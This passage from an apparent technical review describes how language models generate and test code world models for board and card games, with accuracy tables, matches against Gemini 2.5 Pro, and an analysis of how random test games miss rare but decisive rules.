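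Card games need one more function, because the search has to start from a complete position and the player can't see the opponent's cards. The language model writes code that guesses a possible history of the game, including the hidden deals. The tests check that replaying this history gives the player exactly the same observations as the real game did.

### Accuracy and the failure at gin rummy

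The researchers tested ten games, four of which they had invented or altered so that no code for them existed online. The table shows how often the finished programs gave the right result on 10,000 transitions from new games, some played at random and some by a search program that used the true rules. The last column gives the average number of calls to the language model.

| Game | New | Hidden information | Accuracy | Calls |
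|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | No | 100% | 2.0 |
| Connect Four | No | No | 100% | 2.0 |
| Backgammon | No | No | 99.93% | 16.8 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | No | 100% | 2.4 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | No | 100% | 5.2 |
| Leduc poker | No | Yes | 99.77% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | No | Yes | 98.27% | 23.0 |
| Quadranto | Yes | Yes | 100% | 6.0 |
| Hand of War | Yes | Yes | 98.14% | 144.0 |
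| Gin rummy | No | Yes | 74.55% | 500.0 |

New games were no harder than familiar ones, so the system was not just recalling published code. Gin rummy was the only clear failure. Even after 500 calls, its programs passed only 78.16% of the tests they were supposed to satisfy. The paper's main text gives higher figures than its table, 84% on these tests and 79% on new games. The researchers suggest that the cause is the game's scoring, which has several stages. A player ends the hand by "knocking", the opponent may add cards to the knocker's sets, and both then count their unmatched cards. The function that guesses hidden cards passed only 53.76% of its tests on new games.

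### Matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers then matched the code-based agent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and had the same rulebook and sample games. Neither player received a list of legal moves. A player that made an illegal move, crashed or ran out of time forfeited the game. The table combines 100 games with the code-based agent moving first and 100 with it moving second.

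| Game | Code-based agent won | Lost | Drew | Gemini forfeited | Code-based agent forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 | 0 |
| Quadranto | 166 | 26 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Hand of War | 68 | 118 | 14 | 16 | 50 |
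| Gin rummy | 199 | 1 | 0 | 199 | 1 |

In Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe, Gemini almost always played legally but lost because the search played better. In backgammon, generalised chess and gin rummy, it lost by forfeit. Gemini must have known the rules of backgammon, so its 200 forfeits in 200 games were probably due at least partly to trouble writing moves in the required notation. The published counts do not separate formatting errors from illegal moves.

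The code-based agent also broke the rules when its program was wrong. In Hand of War, with a program that was 98% accurate, it forfeited a quarter of its games against Gemini. In gin rummy it looked nearly perfect against Gemini, presumably because Gemini forfeited before the games reached the rules that the program got wrong. Against an agent that ran the same kind of search on the true rules, it forfeited 94% of its games. The average gin rummy scores equal exactly 123 points per forfeit and zero for any other result, so they measure only which player forfeited.

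According to the main text, when the code-based agent played an agent that used the same search with the true rules, neither had a clear advantage in any of the games without hidden information. But in the appendix's results, the code-based agent won only 15 of 200 games of backgammon. Its programs were wrong on about seven transitions in 10,000. Those errors may explain this result, or the two agents may have differed in some other way.

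### Smaller models

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models available in 2025, and repairing a program can take hundreds of calls. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write such programs directly. They assembled 30 games, each with a reference program that Gemini 3 Pro had written and repaired. They first trained the small model to imitate these programs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for code that passed a series of checks.

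The checks work without an existing implementation of the game. The first confirms that the code compiles and has the required functions. The second plays 100 random games to find crashes and contradictions, such as an unfinished position with no legal moves. Closing a corner in tic-tac-toe introduced this fault. A program can pass both checks and still implement the wrong game, such as chess with bishops that move like rooks. The third check compares the program with about five short scenarios per game, which a stronger language model writes from the rules. Some test whether the program rejects an illegal move. For games with hidden information, a fourth check tests the function that reconstructs what a player cannot see.

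Imitation mainly helped the model write valid code, while reinforcement learning made the code follow the rules more closely. Games with hidden information remained difficult. The third check is only as accurate as the stronger model's interpretation of the rules, and five scenarios can easily miss an unusual rule.

### Passing every test without a rule

Five random games are a small sample too. Aguilar Martín (July 2026) asked in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* whether a program that passes all its tests is good enough to play with. For tic-tac-toe, he could check a generated program in all 5,478 reachable positions. It was correct except that it still listed moves in 880 finished positions, a harmless quirk also found in the GDL description of the game.

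For a harder case, Aguilar Martín used one of DeepMind's generalised chess games, in which armies on a five-by-five board try to capture the enemy general. He added a rule that if both generals survive to move 100, counting both sides, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half the games between competent players but only about 2.5% of random games, because most random games end earlier.

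He first measured how much worse an agent plays without the rule. An agent whose hand-written program lacked the rule played 2,400 games against an agent with the full rules and the same search. It scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both agents had the full rules. The difference of 0.091, the play cost, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117. The program was right in at least 98% of the positions that its own search visited, so a test of average accuracy would barely have shown the omission.

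This agent never made an illegal move, because the rule it lacked affects only the result. A program that lacked a rule restricting moves would propose illegal ones.

### The rare-rule law

Suppose a rule takes effect in a share r of random games, and the tests come from N independent random games. As with the chance of a clean game, the chance that none of them shows the rule is (1 − r)ᴺ. The expected loss is

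danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

The table applies this to a rule with a rarity of 2.5% and a play cost of 0.091.

| Random games in the tests | Chance that none shows the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.603 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| 182 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With 20 games, the tests will probably miss the rule. With 100, they miss it in about 8% of attempts to write the program. Danger is an average over many such attempts, and the agent loses the full 0.091 in that 8% and nothing in the rest. The five sample games that DeepMind's system used would miss such a rule 88% of the time, although that system also received the complete rules in prose.

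The second factor follows exactly from the independence of the games, but the play cost has to be measured in experiments. Aguilar Martín proves an upper bound for it. Two agents with the same search and the same random numbers, one using the true rules and the other a faulty program, behave identically until the search first queries the program about something it gets wrong. The play cost therefore cannot exceed the probability that this happens during a game.

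Few rules are both rare in random play and important in skilled play. Aguilar Martín tried six other rules, five of them in Connect Four, and found that rules a skilled player could exploit also came up often in random play. The chess-like game is different because skilled games last longer. Among competent players, 43% of games reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% of random games. The added rule was chosen because of this difference, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

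The law also assumes that a program will be corrected or rejected if the tests include the rule. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 mini write 20 programs from a rulebook that omitted the rule, then tested each on 40 random games. The rule came up in the tests of ten programs, and all ten failed. Nine of the other ten passed. Agents using those nine scored 0.345, a larger loss than with the hand-written program, probably because the generated code had other small faults. When the rulebook included the rule, all 20 programs passed, and agents using them scored 0.471.

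### Telling a model the rule and showing it examples

The tests can therefore reveal that a rule is missing, but in these experiments the language models never worked out the rule from the failed tests. One attempt supplied 54 transitions from real games in which the rule decided the result. After 12 rounds of repair, neither GPT-5.4 nor its mini version had added the rule. Another attempt used 120 transitions from artificial positions, and the larger model's program deteriorated until it got only 0.4% of the test transitions right. When the prompt included the rule, the mini model wrote a correct program on its first attempt.

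A larger experiment produced 120 programs from samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, and none contained the rule. This is limited evidence, because the models had received little information about the rule. Aguilar Martín later discovered that the error messages left out the expected results and that the prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, all too early in a game to involve the rule. He corrected the messages and ran 12 more attempts, in which the messages showed that a position scored as a draw was really a win for one side. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine got everything else right.

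Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate stated rules but do not infer missing ones. Another explanation is that they gave the rulebook priority over the examples. In one extra test, Claude Sonnet identified the conflicting results but concluded that scoring the position as a draw already matched the specification. If the rulebook did say that such games are drawn, the examples contradicted a stated rule instead of filling a gap, and a model asked to follow the rulebook had some reason to ignore them. In the GDL game Farmers, the models did the opposite and added rules that the description lacked. A fairer test of inference would omit from the rulebook what happens at move 100.

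The evidence about examples is also narrow. It comes from one added rule in one game, and nearly all the runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. The other runs, three with Qwen3-Coder and two with Claude Sonnet, also failed to produce the rule. Many of the repair attempts were single runs. Stronger models, or agents that can run their own experiments, might do better. But if the sample never shows the rule, no learner can recover it from the sample alone, because the games look the same with and without it.

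### Choosing better test games

When a rule very rarely applies, adding more random games helps only slowly, so choosing different games may be better. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon as an extreme case. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the safe move at every turn. Any other move loses at once. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. A random game reaches the guessing stage about once in 65,000 attempts, while a skilled one always does.

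He then wrote a program that reverses its conclusion about the opponent's type, but only in the final round. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but lost all 1,200 of its games against a correct program. When he replaced one of the random test games with a skilled one, it failed four checks.

Aguilar Martín produced that skilled game with a program that already had the true rules, which the designer of a code world model may not have. An agent that can play the real game could instead record its own matches and add them to the tests. Its search would then supply positions from the kind of play its program must handle correctly, but a faulty program might steer the agent away from the positions that would expose the fault.
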